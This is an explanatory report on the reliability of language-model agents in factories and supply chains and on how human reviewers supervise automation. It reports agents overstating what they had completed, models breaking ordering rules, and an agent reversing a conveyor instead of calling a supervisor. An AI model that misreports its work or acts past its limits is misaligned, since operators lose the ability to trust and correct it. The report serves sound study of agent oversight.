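Patel and colleagues compared seven models and two ways of organising the work. When the coordinator chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks. When it had to plan all the steps in advance, it completed 38%, and no model completed more than 46% this way. With a plan made in advance, the later steps can't easily be adjusted if the first one shows that a chiller was off.

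Small models did worst on work-order tasks, the ones closest to an operational change. IBM's Granite model, with 8 billion parameters, completed 15 of 20 sensor-data tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3 70B completed 12 of the sensor-data tasks and 7 of the work-order tasks. An agent in the pipe plant might therefore read the pump's vibration correctly but fail to produce a usable maintenance order.

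The researchers examined 881 records of agents at work. They found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it didn't recover properly from an error. The agents in the Korean drying plant also overstated what they had completed. In about 10% of cases, an agent failed to ask for clarification when it should have. Letting the specialist agents ask the coordinator questions raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

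That improvement needs an independent check, because Llama 4 Maverick also scored the answers. The researchers chose it as the judge because it agreed with human experts better than GPT-4.1 did on a sample of 40 tasks, but a model may still score answers that resemble its own too highly.

Scores also vary greatly with the equipment. The completion rate was 26.7% on 15 further questions about compressors in metro trains, but above 90% on 42 questions from a production system. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that *AssetOpsBench* has since grown to 467 scenarios, and that failures occur mainly in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources, or following connections between machines that no record states directly. The pipe plant's problem has all of these features, since the agent must know that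 the noisy pump feeds the line with Friday's order.

#### One success or five in a row

Patel and colleagues argue that industry should ask how often an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ attempts at the same task. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, this measure is

$$\text{Pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

They nevertheless report $k=1$, the ordinary average. An agent that always solves the same 65% of tasks and an agent with a 65% chance on every task would both average 65% with one attempt per task. If they had to succeed five times in a row, the first would still score 65%, but the second would score $0.65^5$, or about 12%. A company could use the first agent by restricting it to the tasks it can do, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

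#### Familiar and unfamiliar equipment

IBM also ran a competition in which teams improved an agent on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then tested each team's agent on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment. Every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for planning and for carrying out a given plan.

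Average planning scores fell from 54% on the public scenarios to 43% on the hidden ones, though teams that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. Average scores for carrying out plans hardly changed, but teams' public and hidden scores had no detectable relationship (the correlation across 13 teams was −0.13). The team that led on the public scenarios dropped from 73% to 45%, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

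The organisers conclude that the public score didn't predict performance on the hidden scenarios, but chance could explain much of this. With 11 scenarios, one more success adds nine percentage points, and the score of an agent with a true success rate of 55% would have a standard deviation of about 15 points from luck alone. The highest public score is especially likely to include some luck. With only 13 teams, there could still be a moderate positive correlation between public and hidden performance. Either way, a buyer can infer little from a vendor's score on a dozen known cases about how the agent will handle a different machine.

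The best systems for carrying out plans used existing designs. Patel and colleagues attribute the systems' success to safeguards such as choosing between several responses, cleaning up the output, limiting the information passed to the model, and providing a fallback when a step failed.

### Ordering in the beer game

In a supply chain, one poor order can lead to others over the following weeks. The beer game, which management schools have used since the 1960s, simulates this with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and a delivery typically takes two weeks. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and together they try to keep the total cost as low as possible.

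Small changes in demand tend to grow as they move up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Suppose demand rises from 4 cases a week to 8, and each player orders what it was just asked for, plus the increase over the original 4 to rebuild its stock. The retailer orders 12, the wholesaler 20, and the distributor 36, and the factory starts production of 68. Players often make the effect worse by forgetting goods they have ordered but not yet received.

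In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents and ran each setup 30 times, for 25 simulated weeks per run. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played in teams under the same conditions. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Without special help, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 33% below the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, averaged 77% below. With a spending limit, shared data and better prompts, the best saving was 80%.

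Beating students in the game doesn't show that an agent would beat the software many companies already use to calculate their orders. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students performed about as well as experienced managers, but both groups were ordering by judgement.

The costs also varied widely between runs with the same demand and the same instructions:

| Agents | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
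|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated games | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentage savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini averaged a third less over 30 runs, but its worst run cost considerably more than the student average. That run matters because a company runs its supply chain only once and will get a single result rather than the average. A full comparison would also need the student teams' worst results, since they must have had bad games too.

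#### Why the orders vary

Long and colleagues divide the variation in an order $q$ into a part that comes from customer demand $D$ and a part that comes from the agents:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(q\mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the average order changes when demand changes, and the second measures how much orders differ between runs with the same demand. To isolate the second term, the researchers held demand at 4 cases a week in every run. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and more further up the chain, and the differences grew over the weeks. An early order that is slightly too large changes the stock and pending deliveries, so the agents face a different situation the following week.

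To make the runs more consistent, Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or 100 answers for every order and used the most common one. Neither number helped. They blame faulty ordering habits, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting goods in transit. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed habit would produce the same orders in every run. Some chance variation must have remained after the vote, perhaps because the model's answers were spread over many quantities and the most common one changed from run to run. The researchers point out that even a little variation grows as it passes up the supply chain.

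In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical language-model agents also amplified orders along the chain, even when demand was simple and known to them. Their orders varied much less than those of human players, and sharing information reduced the amplification for most groups. These results are compatible with the large differences between runs that Long and colleagues found, because an agent can order more smoothly than a person within one game and still play the next game differently.

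#### Limits, information and training

The simplest safeguard that worked was a budget limiting each agent's spending on orders. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by preventing very large orders after a shortage. It saved 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which rarely needed it. This is good evidence for limiting what a plant's purchasing agent can spend.

Giving agents more information sometimes made their decisions worse. Telling every agent the current customer demand reduced costs by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. A company that connects its agent to every available data source should therefore test whether each source improves the agent's decisions.

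Training produced the largest improvement. The software played batches of simulated games with randomly generated demand and adjusted the model towards decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games of the same batch. In the most successful version, it judged each decision by the agent's costs from that week to the end of the game,

$$r_t=-\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}c_\tau$$

where $c_\tau$ is the agent's cost in week $\tau$ and $T$ is the last week. An order that saves money now but causes a shortage three weeks later therefore gets a poor score. After training, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 40% and its worst run cost less than its previous average.

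All four agents shared one model during this training, so it learned from every stage of the chain. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and some were still extreme. Separate training is closer to a real supply chain, where the pipe plant and its resin supplier are unlikely to share their costs or train a model together.

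### Hundreds of actions a day

An agent that acts often can make many errors even if its success rate is high. If it takes $n$ actions a day and each has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the expected number of wrong actions a day is $n\varepsilon$. If errors occur independently, the chance of a day without any is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An agent that acts every five minutes, as Google's cooling system does, takes 288 actions a day.

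| Success rate | Wrong actions a day | Wrong actions a year | Chance of a day without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.4 | 5,256 | Less than one in a million |
| 99% | 2.9 | 1,051 | 5.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.29 | 105 | 75% |

A wrong action may do little harm if the agent soon corrects it, as when a heater is set slightly too high for five minutes. Action limits will also block some of the worst settings. But an excessive resin order can't be corrected afterwards, so the same 99% could be adequate for small set-point adjustments and far too low for purchases.

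Errors can also cluster. For example, a loose vibration sensor can make nearly every action wrong for a day after weeks without errors. Clustering changes the chance of a day without errors but not the expected numbers in the table.

The average also depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose that 2% of an agent's decisions concern exceptions, and that it performs as GPT-4o did in Xia's test, with no routine errors and 41% success on exceptions. Its overall success rate would be 98.8%, compared with 81% in the test, where about a third of the cases were exceptions. It would still make three or four wrong decisions a day, all of them on exceptions, when a mistake is likely to cost the most. A company should ask for separate success rates for routine cases and exceptions.

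Small tests can't show that an agent's error rate is low enough for it to act frequently. After training, GPT-4o made no errors in Xia's 100 cases. An agent with a true error rate of almost 3% would still get all 100 right one time in twenty, and at 288 actions a day it would make eight or nine errors daily. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is right at least 99.9% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error.

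Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time. Ren and colleagues count long tasks among the unsolved problems for industrial agents, because later steps depend on the physical results of earlier ones and a local error can disrupt everything that follows.

### What the simulations leave out

Vyas and Mercangöz made a rare comparison by running the same controllers on real heaters and in a simulation. The PID controller's average error was more than three times as large on the real heaters as in the simulation, and GPT-3.5's was about two-thirds larger. The simulation paused while the model generated an answer, but the real heaters kept running. Each answer took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, so the temperatures it was based on were out of date when it arrived, which caused further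 retries.

Simulated sensors have only the faults that researchers give them. Xia's exceptions include failed sensors, and *AssetOpsBench* includes a chiller that was switched off, so these tests cover some bad or missing data. But a reading that is believable but too high, like the one from the Korean drying plant's transmitter, wouldn't occur in a simulator unless someone thought of adding it.

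The tests also give agents their information in writing. Xia's agents depend on text descriptions of the line, its machines and their functions, and Xia warns that the method may not work where these are incomplete. Operators know much that isn't written down, such as which customer accepts a late delivery or which machine needs a slower start on cold mornings. A test that omits this knowledge can't reveal the mistakes an agent could make in a plant without it.

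The beer game has no people who react to an agent's orders. Its customers still want 8 cases a week however long they wait, while real ones might buy elsewhere. A real supplier that received an order for 68 cases instead of 12 would probably call to check, which could prevent an expensive mistake. But people can also add to the instability, since a wholesaler that finds the agent's orders erratic may hold extra stock and pass larger orders up the chain. The simulated costs could therefore be too high or too low.

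Shadow mode in a working plant would expose an agent to real sensors and incomplete records, but not to people's reactions to its actions.

### Staying within authorised limits

Some models broke limits that were part of the task. In the beer game, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 violated basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. On the real heaters, the software sent GPT-3.5's power settings back for correction 20 times because they were outside the permitted range. These look like failures to follow instructions that ordinary code can easily detect. The agent's decision to reverse the conveyor instead of calling a supervisor is harder to catch, because reversing it was a valid command that the agent had the authority to give.

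In the beer game and the heater test, the models could only return numbers, so the results don't show whether an agent with access to several plant systems would try to use one it wasn't authorized to use.

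## Experiments on people who supervise automation

How well an approval gate works depends on the share of the agent's wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The earlier calculation used 60%, which was an assumption without evidence. Psychologists have measured this share in simulators by giving people an automated aid and making it fail without notice. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow such an aid without checking it enough.

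The experiments described here show how people respond when software that has been right for hours proposes something wrong. None of them had participants approve the actions of a language-model agent, and the aids they used were simpler.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which works like a small process plant. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure and other quantities within a target range until a valve sticks or a sensor fails. The operator must then find the cause, send the right repair order, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

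The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. In the other three, an aid diagnosed every fault, and the amount of the remaining work it did varied by group. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly over two hours, then misdiagnosed the next one.

| Group | What the aid did | What the person did | Wrong diagnoses of the critical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
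| No aid | Nothing | Everything | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | Planned and carried out the response | 6 of 14 |
| Advice | Named the fault and listed the actions | Carried out the actions | 7 of 14 |
| Approval | Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out after confirmation | Confirmed or refused | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The approval group worked with an approval gate, and the advice group worked in advisory mode. People who entered the actions by hand were no more likely to notice the mistake. The differences between the three aided groups could easily be chance, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference.

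In the approval group, nine of 14 people (64%) caught the error. This is close to the invented 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 87%. Manzey and other colleagues had earlier run two studies on a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The share of reviewers who catch an error can therefore vary from 25% to 79% on much the same task, so a company can't simply apply a published figure to its own reviewers.

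Even with these errors, the aid did more good than harm. When it was right, people who used it diagnosed about 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for the group without it. This also means that they refused almost none of its correct diagnoses. If the aid is wrong in a share $p$ of cases and people catch 57% of its errors, they get a share of about

$$1-0.43\,p$$

of all diagnoses right. This falls to 91% when $p$ is about 0.21. By this rough estimate, the aid would have to be wrong one time in five before people did equally well without it. The estimate treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the likelihood that people would check an aid more carefully if it failed so often.

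Other tasks show the same pattern. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, tested people who had to detect conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. They were more accurate with a correct aid than without one, and made more errors when the aid was wrong. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to judge whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. The pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong. In that experiment, an aid that recommended a response did more harm than one that only identified the type of icing. It is therefore unsettled whether advice is generally more dangerous than a diagnosis alone.

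### Checking without noticing

People can check the relevant readings and still follow a wrong diagnosis. In the life-support simulator, each reading was hidden until the participant clicked on it, so Manzey and colleagues could tell which readings each person had opened. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Those who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading once the values contradicted the aid, while the others moved on at their normal pace.

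The second experiment examined this more closely, with 88 students who all used the approval version. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

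Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to check it. A plant therefore can't treat a log of opened charts as proof of careful review. An operator may open the pump's vibration chart before approving a lower speed without taking in what is on it. Locking the "accept" button until someone has opened three charts would not have helped these 16 people. The time a reviewer spends on each chart may be more informative, especially if it never changes.

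People also checked less when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to try out an action and watch its effect. The approval group skipped the most steps on these difficult faults, usually the trial actions. It also sent the right repair order faster, in 21 seconds on average compared with 28 in the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnosis. People seem to accept a diagnosis sooner when the system offers to do the rest of the work.

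The most important checks on a factory agent may be the hard ones. An operator can compare a vibration reading with its limit in seconds, but someone may have to walk to the pump to tell a worn bearing from a loose mounting.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

A later group of studies used a task much closer to factory work. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 different alarms. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff, and had a mean age of 25, according to *Managing the unexpected* (2025). They worked in four groups of 23:

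- The first group had unranked alarms and procedures on paper.
- The second had alarms ranked by importance, and the same paper procedures.
- The third had ranked alarms and procedures on a screen.
- The fourth also had an AI aid that detected faults and suggested what to do.

Participants had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three failures, including a broken pressure controller on the methanol tank.

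Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how the aid works. Engineers first build a diagram of how the plant's variables affect one another, with a probability for each link and a cost or benefit for each outcome. Given the current readings $\epsilon$, the aid scores each possible action $a_i$ as

$$EU(a_i)=\sum_{j} U(a_i,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\epsilon)$$

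where $h_j$ is a possible state of the plant, $P$ is its probability and $U$ is the value of taking that action in that state. It recommends the action with the highest score. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, helps to supply specific values for the controls.

The team's results differ on situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing and is likely to do next. Abbas and colleagues compared 47 people with and without the aid, and report that it lowered perceived workload and raised situation awareness. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also found lower workload, along with better performance, but they warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the aid.

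The choice of measure might explain the difference. Amazu and colleagues had people rate their own awareness in a questionnaire and also asked them, during each scenario, what was happening and what would happen next. Someone with clear instructions may feel well informed without being able to predict the pressure in the tank. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) have published the data, so other researchers can test this explanation.

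The researchers' observations of how people behaved are more useful to a plant designer than these averages. Many participants in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the aid only when they had too little time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the aid. Several people didn't notice a suggestion straight away, and some skipped crucial steps while following one.

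Participants also often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion. In this experiment the button only recorded that they had accepted the advice. At an approval gate, the same lapse would delay a good change while the plant's condition worsened.

In the hardest scenario, a human supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them focused on it exclusively. An agent's message that one alarm matters most would have to compete with the same flood of other alarms.

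These are observations rather than measured effects. The study can show why people neglect advice, but not how often they would catch bad advice, because the failures in the three scenarios were in the plant, not in the aid. An hour of training is also short for a plant with 80 alarms, so people who knew the procedures better might have used the aid differently.

### When the automation stops

An agent can also stop working and leave the operator to run the process. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by taking the aid away for the last 40 minutes. The diagnosis and advice groups, who had carried out the actions themselves, kept the oxygen in range better than at the start, presumably because of the practice. After just two hours, the approval group did slightly worse than at the start. They could still diagnose faults as well as the others, so they had missed practice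 only in the part of the work that the aid had done for them.

A 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, found a similar effect in a planning task. People took longer to reach a decision when they went back to planning without their automated aid. The slowdown was greatest among those whose expert system had acted with their consent, an arrangement that is essentially an approval gate. They also had lower situation awareness than people with less automation.

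Many such experiments together support a general trade-off. As software takes over more of a task, people and software perform better together while the software works, but worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 18 experiments. It used a rank correlation that would be +1 if every increase in automation raised a measure and −1 if every increase lowered it.

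| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show the direction and consistency of the effects but not their size, so a small, statistically significant loss of awareness counts as much as a large one. The results for workload and awareness are also close to what chance could produce.

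The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, as in the step from diagnosing the worn bearing to recommending 54 revolutions. For experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This seems to be the average of only two experiments, both from Manzey's group. They are the life-support experiment with 56 students and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011). These two experiments justify concern about operators who no longer choose any actions, but not a firm rule about where automation should stop.

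#### A test with licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the lumberjack effect in a study of licensed nuclear operators. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation increased their situation awareness, and it did not have the expected effects on their workload or on how they handled failures.

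Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a different kind of failure, because the procedure software kept working while a valve in the simulated plant failed to close. They would expect a working assistant to help with that. They also object that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and that the awareness test asked which readings were important rather than what they showed. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.

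The reply is convincing about what the nuclear experiment tested, so the experiment's result is still useful to a factory. If the pipe plant's pump fails while the agent is working properly, that result gives some reason to expect that the agent will help the operator. The life-support experiments are more relevant if the agent misreads the pump. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect applies to real workplaces is still an open question.

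### When the pair does worse than the software

A reviewer can make an accurate system less accurate. Suppose 95 of an agent's 100 proposals are right. If a reviewer corrects three of the five wrong ones but replaces five good ones with worse choices, the plant ends up with 93 right decisions. The plant may still be better off, depending on what each kind of mistake costs, as in the earlier calculation for an approval gate.

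*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports two experiments on a visual search task under time pressure. Participants didn't make the best use of a highly reliable aid, and the people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

In the life-support experiments, by contrast, people accepted nearly all the good diagnoses, and their main mistake was to accept the bad one as well. A plant therefore has to measure both how often operators refuse good proposals and how often they accept bad ones. Reminders to be more critical might help if operators accept everything, but will make the problem worse if they already refuse many good proposals.

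A search task also has a definite answer, and the participants had no information that the aid lacked. The pipe plant's operator may have information that the agent lacks, such as that a technician has switched the haul-off to manual. The result is evidence against adding a reviewer who has only the agent's data and is less skilled at reading it, but it applies less to a reviewer who can see the line.

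### Remedies

The best-tested remedy is to let people experience a failure. In the second life-support experiment, half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and the other half received only correct ones until the end. The table shows how many people accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
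|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Everyone had received the same warning that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect that the warning alone did not. The early failure also reduced people's trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly as their trust returned, opening 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for those who hadn't seen a failure. The longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors, but 20 cases in two hours may not show the effect of a year of good advice.

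A company could apply this by putting deliberately wrong proposals into simulator training. It could also put a few into the live approval queue, provided that separate software discards any that a reviewer accepts. This would measure how well the company's own reviewers catch errors, which no published experiment can do. About 90 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share they catch to within ten percentage points. The planted errors would need to resemble the agent's real ones.

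Some evidence also supports asking people to decide before they see the agent's advice. In the visual search experiments, time pressure made decisions worse, and the aid reduced this harm only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. In the pipe plant, the buyer could write down how much resin to order before opening the agent's proposal. The buyer would keep some practice at setting orders, and a large difference between the two figures would be a reason to recheck them. But this takes nearly as much work as having no agent, so it suits a few expensive decisions better than 30 repair orders a week.

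The evidence that explanations help supervisors is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that show what the automation is doing. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but no benefit appeared in the third experiment, where the automation took over the steps of a procedure. They advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that behaves like an agent. An agent that resequences production and opens a maintenance order is closer to the automation in that third experiment than to automation that controls a single valve. A language model can also give convincing reasons for a wrong command, as in Xia's test.

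None of these experiments tested a display of the agent's confidence. Such a display might direct attention better than a general warning, because it could mark one proposal in 50 as doubtful. But it would help only if the agent's confidence were lower when the agent is wrong, and a loose sensor could easily produce a confident mistake. A plant can check this in shadow mode by comparing the stated confidence with how often the agent is right. If the stated confidence is unreliable, showing it could make reviewers check wrong proposals less carefully.

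Another possible remedy is to remove the reward for accepting quickly. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which the aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated one, and they coped better when the automation failed. With a later version that required the operator's approval, people could finish sooner by confirming at once, and they checked less. Unequal time pressure and practice make the 2002 result hard to interpret. It still suggests an inexpensive trial in which the software holds every approved change for one minute, so that approving quickly saves no time.

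The evidence supports leaving some of the action to people so that they keep their manual skill. The groups that entered the actions themselves kept improving, while the approval group didn't. Manzey and colleagues suggest an aid that advises but doesn't act as a compromise between good performance and retained skill. In their simulator, the advice group worked more slowly, with the oxygen out of range for about 138 seconds, compared with 103 in the approval group. Bainbridge's idea of regular periods of manual operation would be another way to keep people in practice. These experiments didn't test it directly, so they can't show how many hours a month an operator would need.

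None of this practice would have prevented the errors in the life-support experiment, where the advice group kept its manual skill but still followed the wrong diagnosis as often as anyone else. A plant that wants operators to both spot bad proposals and run the line without the agent has to train them for each skill separately.

### From a laboratory session to a year on shift

Most participants in these experiments were students, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In a reply to a colleague, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not predict behaviour in a real control room. But Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts on a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission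 (NRC) collects data from both licensed operators and novices, and considers that each source has strengths and weaknesses.

Experienced operators would know better than a student what a failing pump sounds like, but they also have other work to do and may have seen the agent be right hundreds of times. Experience could therefore make them either better or worse at catching its errors.

Faults were also much more common than in a plant. In the first life-support experiment, where participants knew that researchers were watching, a fault occurred about every seven minutes. An agent that makes five proposals a day, 2% of them wrong, gives its reviewer a bad one about every ten working days, and the reviewer must stay alert throughout. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that normally develop over months or years had only a few hours to appear, and that their weak evidence of skill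 loss may understate what happens in practice.

Each participant also saw only one or two wrong diagnoses, so the experiments measured how many people miss an error but couldn't show how often each person does. A 20% miss rate could mean that everyone misses one error in five, or that one person in five misses nearly all of them. In the first case, a second reviewer who works independently would reduce missed errors from 20% to 4%. In the second, the company would do better to find out which reviewers need help. To tell which case applies, the company would have to test the same people repeatedly, on different days and with different kinds of error.

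## Company records of accepted and overridden recommendations

Company records, unlike laboratory sessions, cover months or years of ordinary work by people who face the consequences of their decisions. The logs show how often people overrode the software, that is, changed or refused its recommendations. Most logs can't show whether people were right to do so, because they don't contain what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from forecasting, shops and warehouses, where researchers have found ways to estimate this.

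### Forecasts that planners changed

In demand forecasting, the software's figure and the planner's can both be compared with the same sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies, where planners could adjust the software's initial forecast. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

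*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the four companies. Three made drugs, food and household products, and forecast monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly, and the only one where adjustments didn't help overall. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts, the other two manufacturers just over 60%, and the retailer 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The table shows the error as a percentage of actual sales for the forecasts that people changed.

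| Change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% | 21% |

When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose, mostly because a minority of the raised forecasts were far too high. Percentage error exaggerates this somewhat, because a forecast of twice the actual sales counts as a 100% error but a forecast of half the actual sales counts as only 50%. This asymmetry doesn't affect the share of changes made in the wrong direction, which was also smaller for lowered forecasts than for raised ones.

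Lowering a forecast may also look like a better decision than it was, because if the company then stocks too little and runs out, its recorded sales will be low too and the forecast will seem correct.

Fildes and colleagues used the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by less than the median amount, they had the direction right 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. A planner who knows about a forthcoming promotion has information to add to the software's forecast, but one who raises it by 3% may only be reacting to last month's sales.

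After a change in the wrong direction at the manufacturers, 33% of the next changes were also in the wrong direction, about the usual rate. This counts against the explanation that planners were right about the demand and wrong only about the month, because they should then rarely have been wrong again in the following period.

### Overrides tested at random

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily earn more money. People also choose which recommendations to override, so a simple comparison of overridden and accepted recommendations would compare different kinds of cases. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at a car-parts retailer, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer's software identified products to remove from particular stores, but its merchants, the staff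 who decide what the stores carry, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% or so of the stores and the merchants in the rest.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may know which car models are becoming common. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises data from another large retailer that fit this explanation. Managers there improved on the software when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but made results worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

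If the retailer had abolished overrides because of the average, it would have lost the merchants' contribution on growing products. It could instead have let them keep overriding recommendations for those products only. The pipe plant could similarly require a buyer's approval for a resin it has rarely ordered and let the agent reorder the usual one.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that letting merchants intervene raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with automation alone. The sample included 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. This time the merchants adjusted the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, rather than overriding the software's final decision.

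That difference might explain the change of sign, because a merchant who corrects the forecast adds knowledge without having to redo the calculation. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, so they can't settle the question. The idea is still worth trying in a factory. An operator who knows that the haul-off is on manual control can refuse the agent's proposal of 54 revolutions, or enter that fact and have the agent recalculate. Entering the fact keeps whatever was good in the proposal, and the agent also uses the correction in its other plans.

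### Packing instructions at Alibaba

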